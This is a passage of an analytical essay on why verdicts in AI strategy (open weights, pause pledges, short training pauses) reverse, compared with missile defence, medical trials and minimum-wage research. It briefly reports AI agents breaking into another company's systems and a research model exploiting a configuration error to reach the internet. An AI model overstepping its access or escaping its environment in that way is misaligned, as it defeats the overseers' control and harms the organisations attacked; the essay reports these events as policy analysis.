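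Then opinion moved partly back. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the danger of open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what people can already do with search engines and other models. The same year, an American government agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being, because there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong reasoning model. Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August it released two of its own.

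DeepSeek's release weakened the case for withholding model weights. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, a lab that withholds its own weights prevents little misuse and leaves users to build on the rival's system. Whether a release does more good than harm therefore depends on what others have released as well as on how dangerous the model is. Research on misuse can improve estimates of the danger, but what others have released can change overnight.

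In late 2026 Anthropic postponed training a new model, partly to protect its weights from theft, and agreed to let METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluate its models and safety practices, as UNN reported in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Someone could favour both protecting weights and admitting inspectors, because publishing a model gives power to everyone who downloads it, while inspection mostly gives outsiders knowledge. A debate about "openness" that doesn't separate the two can appear to reverse when people have only changed which kind they are discussing.

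### One company pausing alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI systems by how dangerous they might be and set safety measures for each level. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless state was close to causing a global catastrophe.

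In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters could call this realism, because few rivals had made a comparable promise and Congress had passed no law that bound them all, while critics could call it a broken pledge. The new rule makes the decision to pause depend on the size of the lead, as it should under race models.

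#### A summer and autumn of short pauses

Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic said that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times reported that training resumed on 1 October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), and The Tribune reported that the pause lasted 11 days (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

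Amodei called for something broader on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the extra time. The models of that period couldn't deceive or plan coherently, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. He wanted to act now because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it began to help build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do.

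By his own account, Amodei was right both times and the effect of a slowdown changed in between. This is hard to check. Signers of the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause could answer that extra time would have helped even then, for example to write laws or set up institutions to inspect AI companies. On their view, he made a mistake in 2023 and has partly corrected it.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one on its own, which was to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The other two were for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, and then to involve authoritarian governments as far as possible. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and that Altman agreed on the same day that the industry should slow down. Altman also promised to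 match the commitment on evaluators, the least demanding part of the plan.

#### Six weeks

Anthropic went further on 30 November. It said it had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", but that he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

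One commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained how these positions fit together. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops for good, a rival wins and the chance falls to 60 per cent. A short delay, though, might not lose the race. Suppose, with another invented number, that six weeks of extra work raises Anthropic's own chance to 82 per cent. As with the four-month slowdown, whether the delay helps depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. It helps only if it has less than a one-in-eleven chance of handing the race to a rival. If the lead at the finish is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, that chance is one in four, which is too high.

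The commenter's numbers leave out what rivals believe about themselves. If every company thinks it is the careful one, each will do the same calculation and conclude that it must not stop alone. They can't all be right, and a company that is wrong can't easily tell. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe below one per cent if his own company gets there first. Anyone that confident in their own company should want it to rush whenever its lead is in doubt.

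Amodei also defends being in the lead as a way to influence other companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this the race to the top, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is therefore also drawing others into a race to superintelligence, which is a mistake if the practices at the top aren't safe enough. He also pointed to Amodei's concession that the method works to some extent from second place. If so, a company that slows down and loses its lead gives up less influence than opponents of a unilateral pause assume.

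#### Did anyone pay a price?

These pauses should be the best evidence so far about what happens when one company slows down, but they are poor evidence because they were short, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same months, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the October prospectus for its share sale, and the writer accepted that the schedule had changed in some way, because a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products during the delay, including new models in September and November. According to UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of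 the delay.

Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, but Anthropic waits only 14. The gap is a rough measure of how much the company thinks it would lose by acting alone. UNN attributed the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Fourteen days may simply be as long as Anthropic can wait under that pressure, or it may be an experiment, as Amodei called it, and he has said the wait may grow. A longer wait adopted after a law binds every leading developer would fit either explanation.

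A long delay may also set a company back further now than it would have in 2023, depending on what work stops. UNN reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, a company that stopped using AI's help for six weeks would now lose about three weeks of progress, while one that stopped all work for six weeks would lose twice as much progress as it used to.

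The policy changed in February mainly because too few rivals had followed. Changed conditions were the main cause of the short pauses, and new data from the security incidents was a close second. OpenAI's pauses are the simplest to explain. It stopped because its agents had got out, and it would have had that reason even without rivals.

### Sorting the causes

The two changes from Bostrom's list and the six in these three cases make eight changes of opinion or policy. Each has a main cause, and most have a second.

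| What changed | Main cause | Also involved |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead: from good to disputed | Better argument | None |
| Growth of effective altruism: from good to disputed | New data | None |
| Public alarm: from good to suspect | Rivals' responses | New data |
| Public alarm: from suspect to more favoured | Changed conditions | New data |
| Openness: from good to suspect | Changed conditions | Rivals' responses |
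| Open weights: from suspect to partly accepted | Rivals' responses | New data |
| Pledge to pause: from made to dropped | Rivals' responses | Changed conditions |
| Short pauses: from rejected to adopted | Changed conditions | New data |

On this count, six of the eight reversals came mainly from changed conditions or rivals' responses, as the race explanation predicts, and two came mainly from people learning that they had been mistaken. But two of the six could be classified differently. West would say that those who raised the alarm misjudged a risk they already knew about, which would make the first change on alarm a corrected mistake. Anthropic may also have been wrong in 2023 about how many rivals would follow its example. Moving both rows would make the count four to four.

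Even six out of eight is weak evidence. If each change were equally likely to be a corrected mistake or a response to circumstances, six or more of the eight would be responses to circumstances about one time in seven. The eight are also not independent, since the same few people, notably Altman and Amodei, appear in most of them. And the three measures were chosen because people argue about them. A selection of uncontroversial measures, such as training more safety researchers, would include hardly any reversals.

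Several rows also record what companies did, which is a poor guide to what strategists believed. OpenAI had commercial reasons both to close its models and to reopen some of them, and those reasons are weak evidence about whether openness reduces the risk of disaster. Some people at MIRI never thought openness was safe, so they did not reverse their position.

The table supports West on one point, because none of the eight reversals came from a consideration that was new since 2016. Bostrom had already named the attention hazard, critics had objected to openness, and OpenAI's founders had worried about one company controlling advanced AI. The fraud at FTX surprised nearly everyone, but the idea that a large donor might disgrace a movement was not new. DiGiovanni can still say that in each case people understood the consideration only in outline.

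A participant in the same exchange raised a more basic objection, that effective altruism is too young for its history to show much about unawareness of the far future. People might foresee most of what matters over ten to fifty years but little of what matters over a thousand. The eight changes in twelve years of AI strategy can only test whether its near-term verdicts are stable.

### Why backfires are easy to find

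Albert Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) gives a reason to distrust some of these stories. Hirschman, an economist, studied two centuries of argument against reform and found that opponents kept using the same few arguments. One was the perversity thesis, the claim that an attempt to improve something will make it worse. Opponents said that the French Revolution would end in tyranny, that votes for the poor would weaken liberty, and that welfare payments would create poverty. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes happen, but he thought people claimed them far more often than they occurred, because the argument is simple and surprising and flatters whoever makes it.

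Claims that a measure will backfire are especially easy to make in AI strategy, because almost any action affects a rival, an investor or a voter. People can describe how the harm might happen without saying how likely it is. Publishing safety research could help careless developers, keeping it secret could stop other companies from using it, and funding it could free a company's own money for making models more capable. Even if these effects are real, they could be small enough that the measure still works. Seat belts may lead some drivers to take more risks, and in 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that such effects had cancelled out the benefits of American car safety rules. Later studies of seat belt laws found that the laws saved lives.

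Backfires are also easier to remember than successes, and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is the kind of story people keep telling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten actions in a hundred backfire, and that people retell nine of the ten backfires but only nine of the ninety successes. A newcomer who learned the field's history from these stories would think half of all actions backfire, when the true figure is a tenth.

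Hirschman's suspicion applies less well here because he was writing about people who disliked the reforms they criticised, while most people who say AI safety work backfires want it to succeed. They have less reason to exaggerate, though they can still be drawn to a clever argument. A strategist who dismissed every warning as rhetoric would have dismissed the attention hazard in 2011.

He also found that reformers have a matching habit of insisting that disaster will follow unless people act at once. AI strategists make the same argument when they say that somebody worse will build the technology if they hold back. It is as easy to make as the perversity claim, and a ladder like Bostrom's can grow by alternating between the two. The best protection is to ask for a mechanism that somebody could check. Amodei's story about recruits is easier to check than most, since a researcher could ask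 the companies that lost those candidates whether they changed anything as a result.

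## Whether nuclear strategy, medicine and economics outgrew their reversals

Twelve years of AI strategy is too short a record to show whether reversals become less common as a field ages. If youth is the cause, older fields should reverse less. Nuclear strategy is about eighty years old and has armed rivals, but almost no events to learn from. Medicine has randomised trials and usually no adversary. Economists who study the minimum wage have plenty of data, but they still argue about whether it reduces employment.

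### Missile defence

Soon after Hiroshima, shooting down nuclear weapons seemed an obvious goal, since a defence that worked would save lives. By the late 1960s many American strategists thought that a good defence could make things worse, because they had come to rely on deterrence, in which each superpower can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither dares to start a war. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967), then the American defence secretary, said that about 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons.

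His figures help explain how a defence might backfire. If a Soviet defence stopped half of the 2,200 weapons, 1,100 would still get through, far more than the 400 needed for deterrence. If it stopped nine in ten, only 220 would get through, and the United States could no longer count on deterring an attack. It could restore the threat by building 1,800 more weapons, since a tenth of 4,000 is 400. Both countries would have spent a fortune only to leave deterrence as it was, and if the defence failed, 4,000 weapons would land instead of 2,200.

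McNamara thought the Soviets would react the same way. University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* reproduces his warning that a heavy American system would give them a strong motive to build enough weapons to cancel it out. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". He had already made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June. National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

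Yet on the same day McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence. A press report of the time, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, describes a "thin" system costing 5 billion dollars and aimed at China, whose arsenal was still rudimentary enough for a modest defence to stop. McNamara could therefore consistently hold that missile defence was harmful against a rival who could easily build more missiles but useful against one who couldn't. The thin system also offered a political compromise. According to the U.S. State Department's official history, he told President Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full system.

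Supporters of the heavy system lost the argument for a generation. In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. Each country could defend two small areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and in 1974 they cut this to one area. The treaty also banned defences based in space. American policy began to turn again in 1983, when President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles. In 2002 the United States left the treaty, arguing that the Soviet Union was gone and that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against smaller hostile states such as North Korea.

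Later events don't settle whether McNamara was right. People who share his view point out that in 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons, including a glider designed to evade defences and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. But both superpowers' stocks of long-range warheads grew for more than a decade after they signed it, and the number deployed fell by more than half in the sixteen years after the United States left. Among other things, missiles with several warheads spread in the 1970s and new agreements cut arsenals after the Cold War, so these trends don't show what would have happened under a different policy on defence.

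The dispute is as lively now as it was in 1967. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that threats have multiplied while rockets, sensors and computing have become cheaper or better. It also argues that an imperfect shield can help, because attackers are less likely to strike if they doubt they would succeed. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* counters that rivals react to what a system might become as well as to what it can do, so even a shield that doesn't work could provoke them. Russia could respond quickly, because the treaty that limited its deployed warheads expired in February 2026.

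The Pentagon's actual plan is more modest, at least at first. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the stage due by 2028 would focus on defending against surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). That is fairly close to McNamara's thin system. Guetlein puts the cost at 185 billion dollars over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated 1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that would do everything in Trump's order.

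The two countries have since switched positions on missile defense. In January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, a senior Russian official, called the Golden Dome project highly provocative, arguing that offensive and defensive weapons are inseparable (Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump's Golden Dome as 'provocative'*). McNamara had tried to explain nearly the same point to Kosygin.

### Whether nuclear theory advanced

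Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, the standard history of the subject, find that knowledge has accumulated, but they see "a marked cyclical character to the debates" and say that some of the best minds of the age have found no definitive answers. They attribute this to a lack of experience. Nobody has fought a war with nuclear weapons since 1945, and because deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, it is hard to tell success from luck.

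Eighty years without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of getting through eighty years without one is about 45 per cent at the higher rate and 92 per cent at the lower, so eighty years of peace only doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one about a one-in-three chance.

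Even Freedman's own verdict on nuclear strategy has changed. *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021) compares all four editions of his book. The early editions suggested that nuclear strategy was hardly strategy at all, since nobody could find a use for the weapons that served a worthwhile political purpose. By 2003 Freedman thought this conclusion was mistaken, and the reviewers couldn't tell what had changed his mind. The 2019 edition drops an earlier claim that leaders had "successfully managed" the Cuban missile crisis, and it attributes the survival of several close calls partly to good luck.

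Nuclear strategy still made some progress. Since the 1960s, anyone proposing a large missile defence has been asked how the other side would respond, and Golden Dome's supporters do try to answer. Strategists can now say fairly exactly what they disagree about, including how much a rival would build, how well the interceptors would work and what they would cost. But the answers depend on the rival's choices and on equipment nobody has used in a nuclear war, so better theory hasn't ended the argument.

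Egeland and colleagues suggest that the arguments may also recur partly because people have a stake in them. They quote the political scientist Stephen Walt, who observed in 1987 that the armed forces, arms contractors and defence think tanks have the most at stake in strategic debates and the most power to shape them. If he was right, some of the cycle comes from money rather than a lack of knowledge, and neither more research nor a calmer race would remove that part. The same may be true of AI strategy, because the leading companies employ or fund many of the people who study what those companies should do.

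### What trials did for medicine

Medicine is by far the oldest of the three fields, but age alone did little to improve it. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. Medicine improved when its methods changed, especially after 1948, when British researchers published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that is usually regarded as the first modern randomised trial. Researchers in such a trial assign patients at random to the treatment or an alternative. The groups are then alike on average in every other respect, so a large enough difference in their outcomes can be attributed to the treatment.

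*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in *The New England Journal of Medicine* to see how often trials overturned what doctors were already doing. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, about as many found it no better than a lesser alternative (146) as reaffirmed it (138), and the other 79 were inconclusive, as HospiMedica reported.

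Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked at more journals and counted only randomised trials. Of the 3,017 trials they found of a medical practice, 1,373 tested new practices and the other 1,644 tested established ones. About a quarter of the trials of established practices (396) were reversals. The two studies covered different journals with different methods, so the difference between their results doesn't show that medicine became more reliable. Neither figure applies to everything doctors do, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts.

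These reversals aren't quite changes of sign. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count a practice as reversed if it is no better than an earlier or lesser one, which could mean that it does nothing. But a useless treatment still has costs and side effects, so the verdict usually does change from good to bad. For example, guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. A trial of about 2,500 patients largely settled the question. Clots developed in 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those who didn't, but 5 per cent of the wearers had complications, against 1 per cent of the others.

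Other disputes took longer. Doctors began prescribing hormones to women after the menopause in the 1940s, hoping to delay the illnesses of age. In the 1970s studies linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb. Researchers then thought that adding a second hormone would remove the extra risk, and by the 1990s hormone therapy was among the most commonly prescribed treatments. Large trials then found a complicated mixture of benefits and harms, and the researchers concluded that the therapy was not a suitable way to prevent chronic disease. This looks very like one of Bostrom's ladders, except that the last step was to count how many women fell ill, which measured the known and unknown effects on their health together.

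Trials don't end every dispute. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their 396 reversals against systematic reviews, which combine all the good studies of a question. The reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. The list includes yearly breast screening for women in their forties, based on a trial of about 161,000 women. Those invited for screening were 17 per cent less likely to die of breast cancer, but the margin of error ran from a 34 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase, so the result could have been due to chance. Counting this as a reversal treats an unproven benefit as a nonexistent one. Longer follow-up of the same trial, reported in 2020, did show fewer breast cancer deaths in the first ten years. In 2024 an influential American panel advised women to start screening at 40, after years of leaving the decision to them and their doctors.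 Screening also leads to unnecessary treatment, so whether its benefits outweigh its harms remains in dispute.

Even when trials settle whether one practice works, doctors keep adopting new practices that may turn out not to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors adopt 100 new practices a year on weak evidence, that 25 of them are useless, and that researchers catch each useless one ten years later. After the first ten years, journals will report 25 reversals every year, however old medicine becomes, even though no practice reverses twice. The number falls only if doctors test practices better before adopting them. Cancer medicine may be closer to doing so. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers 1,542 randomised trials from ten years of leading cancer journals, and two thirds of the trials tested new practices. Only 64 of the 1,542 were reversals,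 or 13 per cent of the trials that tested an established practice.

The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of a field's maturity. A better measure is whether people keep reopening the same question. Medical researchers usually don't, but nuclear strategists have kept reopening the question of missile defence since the 1960s.

### An adversary inside medicine

Medicine does have one kind of opponent, bacteria that evolve resistance, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an adversary from the effect of poor data. Doctors treated gonorrhoea with penicillin from the 1940s until too many strains had become resistant. American guidelines later recommended a family of antibiotics called fluoroquinolones, dropped them in 2007 for the same reason, and in 2012 stopped recommending the main tablet that had replaced them. The trials were good and most of the advice was right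 when doctors gave it, but a drug that cured nearly everybody in one decade failed many people two decades later because the bacteria had evolved.

This is the pattern that the structural explanation predicts, and it has done little damage to medical knowledge. The World Health Organization advises changing the standard drug once about 5 per cent of samples are resistant. Laboratories can test the samples, so doctors know roughly when the advice will change and why. In nuclear strategy the equivalent figure would be the number of missiles a rival would build in response to a defence, which no laboratory can measure. Unlike bacteria, a government can also study its rival's strategy and pretend to be vulnerable to it.

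So an adversary alone is enough to keep the advice changing, but people may still know which advice is right at any given time.

### The minimum wage

Most economists used to think that a minimum wage reduces employment, because employers buy less labor when its price rises. In a survey of American economists published in 1979, about nine in ten agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers.

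In a 1994 paper, David Card and Alan Krueger tested whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept $4.25. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before the change and again several months after it. Counting part-timers as half, the average number of full-time workers per restaurant rose from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. If New Jersey would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania, the higher wage added about 2.8 workers per restaurant. The range around that estimate was wide, from almost nothing to more than five, but there was no sign of the expected job losses.

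The economists David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from restaurants in the same two states and found that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with government records, which showed little effect in either direction. Hundreds of studies have followed, and recent reviews still seem to disagree. In a 2022 review of American research, Neumark and Peter Shirley reported that about 79 per cent of studies found job losses. In a 2024 review of 72 published studies, Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer looked at the size of the losses. In the median study, employment fell by 0.13 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the affected workers' pay.

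The reviews are compatible. If ten studies found changes of −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.15, −0.1, −0.1, −0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.1, eight would be negative but the median would be only −0.1. The share of negative results may also be inflated, because journals seem to have preferred papers that found job losses. In a 2009 analysis of 64 American studies, Hristos Doucouliagos and Tom Stanley found strong signs of this bias and, after correcting for it, little or no effect on employment.

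When the true effect is close to zero, small differences in method are enough to change the sign of an estimate, so economists may dispute the sign for as long as they study the effect. But the answer matters much less than it used to. Suppose a higher minimum wage raises the pay of 1,000 workers by 10 per cent, from $12 to $13.20 an hour.

| Change in jobs per 1 per cent rise in pay | Workers still employed | Their total pay per hour |
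|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 1,010 | $13,332 |
| 0 | 1,000 | $13,200 |
| −0.13 | 987 | $13,028 |
| −0.40 | 960 | $12,672 |
| −0.91 | 909 | $11,999 |

Before the rise their total pay was $12,000. Low-paid workers as a group therefore gain unless about 91 of the 1,000 lose their jobs, seven times the loss in the middle study. Losing 13 jobs rather than none matters a great deal to those 13 workers, but the group's total pay rises either way. In 2013 a panel of leading economists that the University of Chicago polls regularly was more divided over job losses than over whether to raise the minimum wage. Asked whether a federal minimum of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34 per cent agreed and 32 per cent disagreed. But 47 per cent thought the rise worth having on balance, and only 11 per cent thought it wasn't.

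Economists also have a theory of when a minimum wage should raise employment and when it should lower it. Suppose a café has three workers at $12 an hour, each of whom brings in $15, and would have to offer $13 to attract a fourth. Because it would have to pay everyone the same, the fourth worker would cost $16 an hour, which is $13 in wages plus $1 more for each of the others, so the café doesn't hire. With a legal minimum of $13, the three already earn that much, so a fourth costs only $13 and is worth hiring. With a minimum of $16, the café loses money on every worker and starts to cut jobs. A modest minimum can raise employment where employers have this kind of power over pay, but a high enough one will lower it anywhere. The useful question is then how high a minimum can go in a particular place before employment falls, which economists can study by comparing many places.

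More data thus left economists less certain than they were in 1979 about the sign of the minimum wage's effect on jobs. Karnofsky similarly remarked that his own odds of doing good get closer to even as he learns more, which in his case was an argument for pessimism. Economists became less certain of the sign because the effect turned out to be small, so people who care about the pay of poor workers had less reason to worry about it. That reassurance isn't available for an AI strategy measure whose large benefits and large harms nearly cancel.

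### What made verdicts settle

Repeated cases, randomisation, a stable object of study, and agreement on what counts as a good outcome seem to have helped in these fields.

| Field | Repeated cases | Randomisation | Stable object | Agreed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strategy | Almost none | No | No, since rivals respond | Yes, but nobody can observe how close war came |
| Medicine | Millions of patients | Yes | Mostly, except for germs | Mostly, such as survival |
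| Minimum wage | Hundreds of increases | No, but neighbouring places give a comparison | Fairly | On jobs and pay, but not on how to weigh them |
| AI strategy | Very few | For some smaller questions | No | Only in part |

The shortage of repeated cases is the hardest problem for AI strategists to fix, and randomisation can only partly help. Researchers can't randomise a pause in AI development, but they can run randomised trials on smaller questions that larger verdicts depend on, such as which warnings persuade voters, or whether outside evaluators find more faults when companies give them more access.

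Evidence has already gone out of date on how much AI speeds up programming, which affects how quickly AI can help to build its successors. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they had expected to be faster. METR later found that AI's help nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improved, but this isn't a clean reversal because it concerns different people and a different measure. The trial was a good one, but within about a year programmers had stopped using the tools it tested. A medical trial of compression stockings stays relevant for much longer because the human body changes far more slowly than AI tools.

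For this reason, a stable object of study may matter as much to AI strategy as randomisation does. Strategists could get closer to one by studying things that change more slowly than the models do, such as how governments respond to a rival's new weapon, how companies behave under commercial pressure and how long it takes to build a chip factory. Findings about these should last longer, though a new kind of technology could overturn them too.

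Nearly everyone in AI strategy wants to avoid extinction, but they disagree about long leads because some fear a human takeover much more than others do. They could instead agree to judge measures by something they can count, such as how often AI agents escape their test environments. But an agreed metric can settle an argument on the wrong side if it isn't the thing people care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had had a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. When researchers ran a randomised trial and counted deaths, more than twice as many patients had died on the drugs as on a placebo. In AI strategy, nobody can yet run a trial that measures the outcomes people care about.

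### How much three fields can prove

Three cases are enough to refute the claim that age alone cures reversals. Nuclear strategists have argued about missile defence for about sixty years, and bloodletting lasted far longer than that. But three cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. Medicine meets all of them to some degree, and nuclear strategy meets hardly any. The gonorrhoea example helps to separate them because it combines an adversary with good data. Advice about diet combines poor data with no adversary. Food doesn't respond to guidelines, but researchers can rarely control what people eat for thirty years. American guidelines told people for decades to limit the cholesterol in their food to 300 milligrams a day, then dropped the number in 2015. This suggests that poor data can produce reversals without any race, as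 the young-field explanation requires.

The choice of disputes matters at least as much as the choice of fields. Missile defence and the minimum wage are famous because people never stopped arguing about them, and a history of nuclear strategy or economics that began with settled questions would look quite different. Nuclear strategy has some settled questions. American engineers began fitting warheads with locks against unauthorised use in the early 1960s, and the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. Some officers worried that the locks might delay a launch in wartime, but hardly anyone has since argued that the locks or the hotline made war more likely. Neither protected one side from the other's missiles, so a rival had little reason to build anything in response.

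## Whether evidence can arrive before decisions must be made

Doctors prescribed postmenopausal hormone therapy for about fifty years before large trials showed its effects. AI strategists may have far less time. Even if better theory and data would settle which measures help, governments and companies may make the important choices first.

Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, come close to this position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They listed about 400 research questions whose answers would help people get through the arrival of advanced AI, but expected to make progress on only a small subset. They thought AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. They propose building the means to halt AI development worldwide to give the field time to mature, which they think could take decades.

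Barnett and Scher can recommend a halt because they are already confident that the present course leads to catastrophe. But people dispute the effect of a halt, and someone without that confidence would need evidence that it does good before the halt could give them time to collect that evidence.

### Six doublings

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes 50 per cent of the time. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both put the doubling time at about four months, though the institute's figure uses a stricter success rate of 80 per cent.

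If the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years. When a two-year study tests the best system available on its first day, the best systems on its last day will handle tasks 64 times as long. For example, if the tested system could do an hour's work, the later ones could do eight working days' worth. The gap depends heavily on the rate, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a longer doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

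| Length of study | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

A system that handles tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as able or as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, which much other work lacks. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can be sure that the doubling has continued at the same rate. The lag matters only for findings that depend on what AI systems can do, so a study of how people behave in a race can take two years and lose very little of its relevance.

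### A twenty-minute game

Han, whose race models are part of the case for permanent reversals, ran such a study with Elias Fernández Domingos, in sessions of about twenty minutes each. They registered their hypotheses in May 2024, collected data until July 2025 and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, recruited online. Each player ran a company racing against the other's. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The winner got 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one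 who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Even in the 90 per cent group, a player can gain by choosing Unsafe once. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright with 110 points but has a 10 per cent chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. Choosing Unsafe in every round against the same opponent averages only about 12.

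From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that the size of the gambles people took in a separate task would be linked to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. About 69 per cent of that group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, and the difference in behaviour isn't statistically significant once the analysis allows for nationality and other characteristics.

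The main findings therefore come from an exploratory search for other patterns. The strongest was that people followed their rivals. For someone who has just chosen Safe and would otherwise have a 56 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next, the estimate rises to about 70 per cent if the rival has just chosen Unsafe. The effect is about half as large and narrowly misses significance in the researchers' preplanned regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

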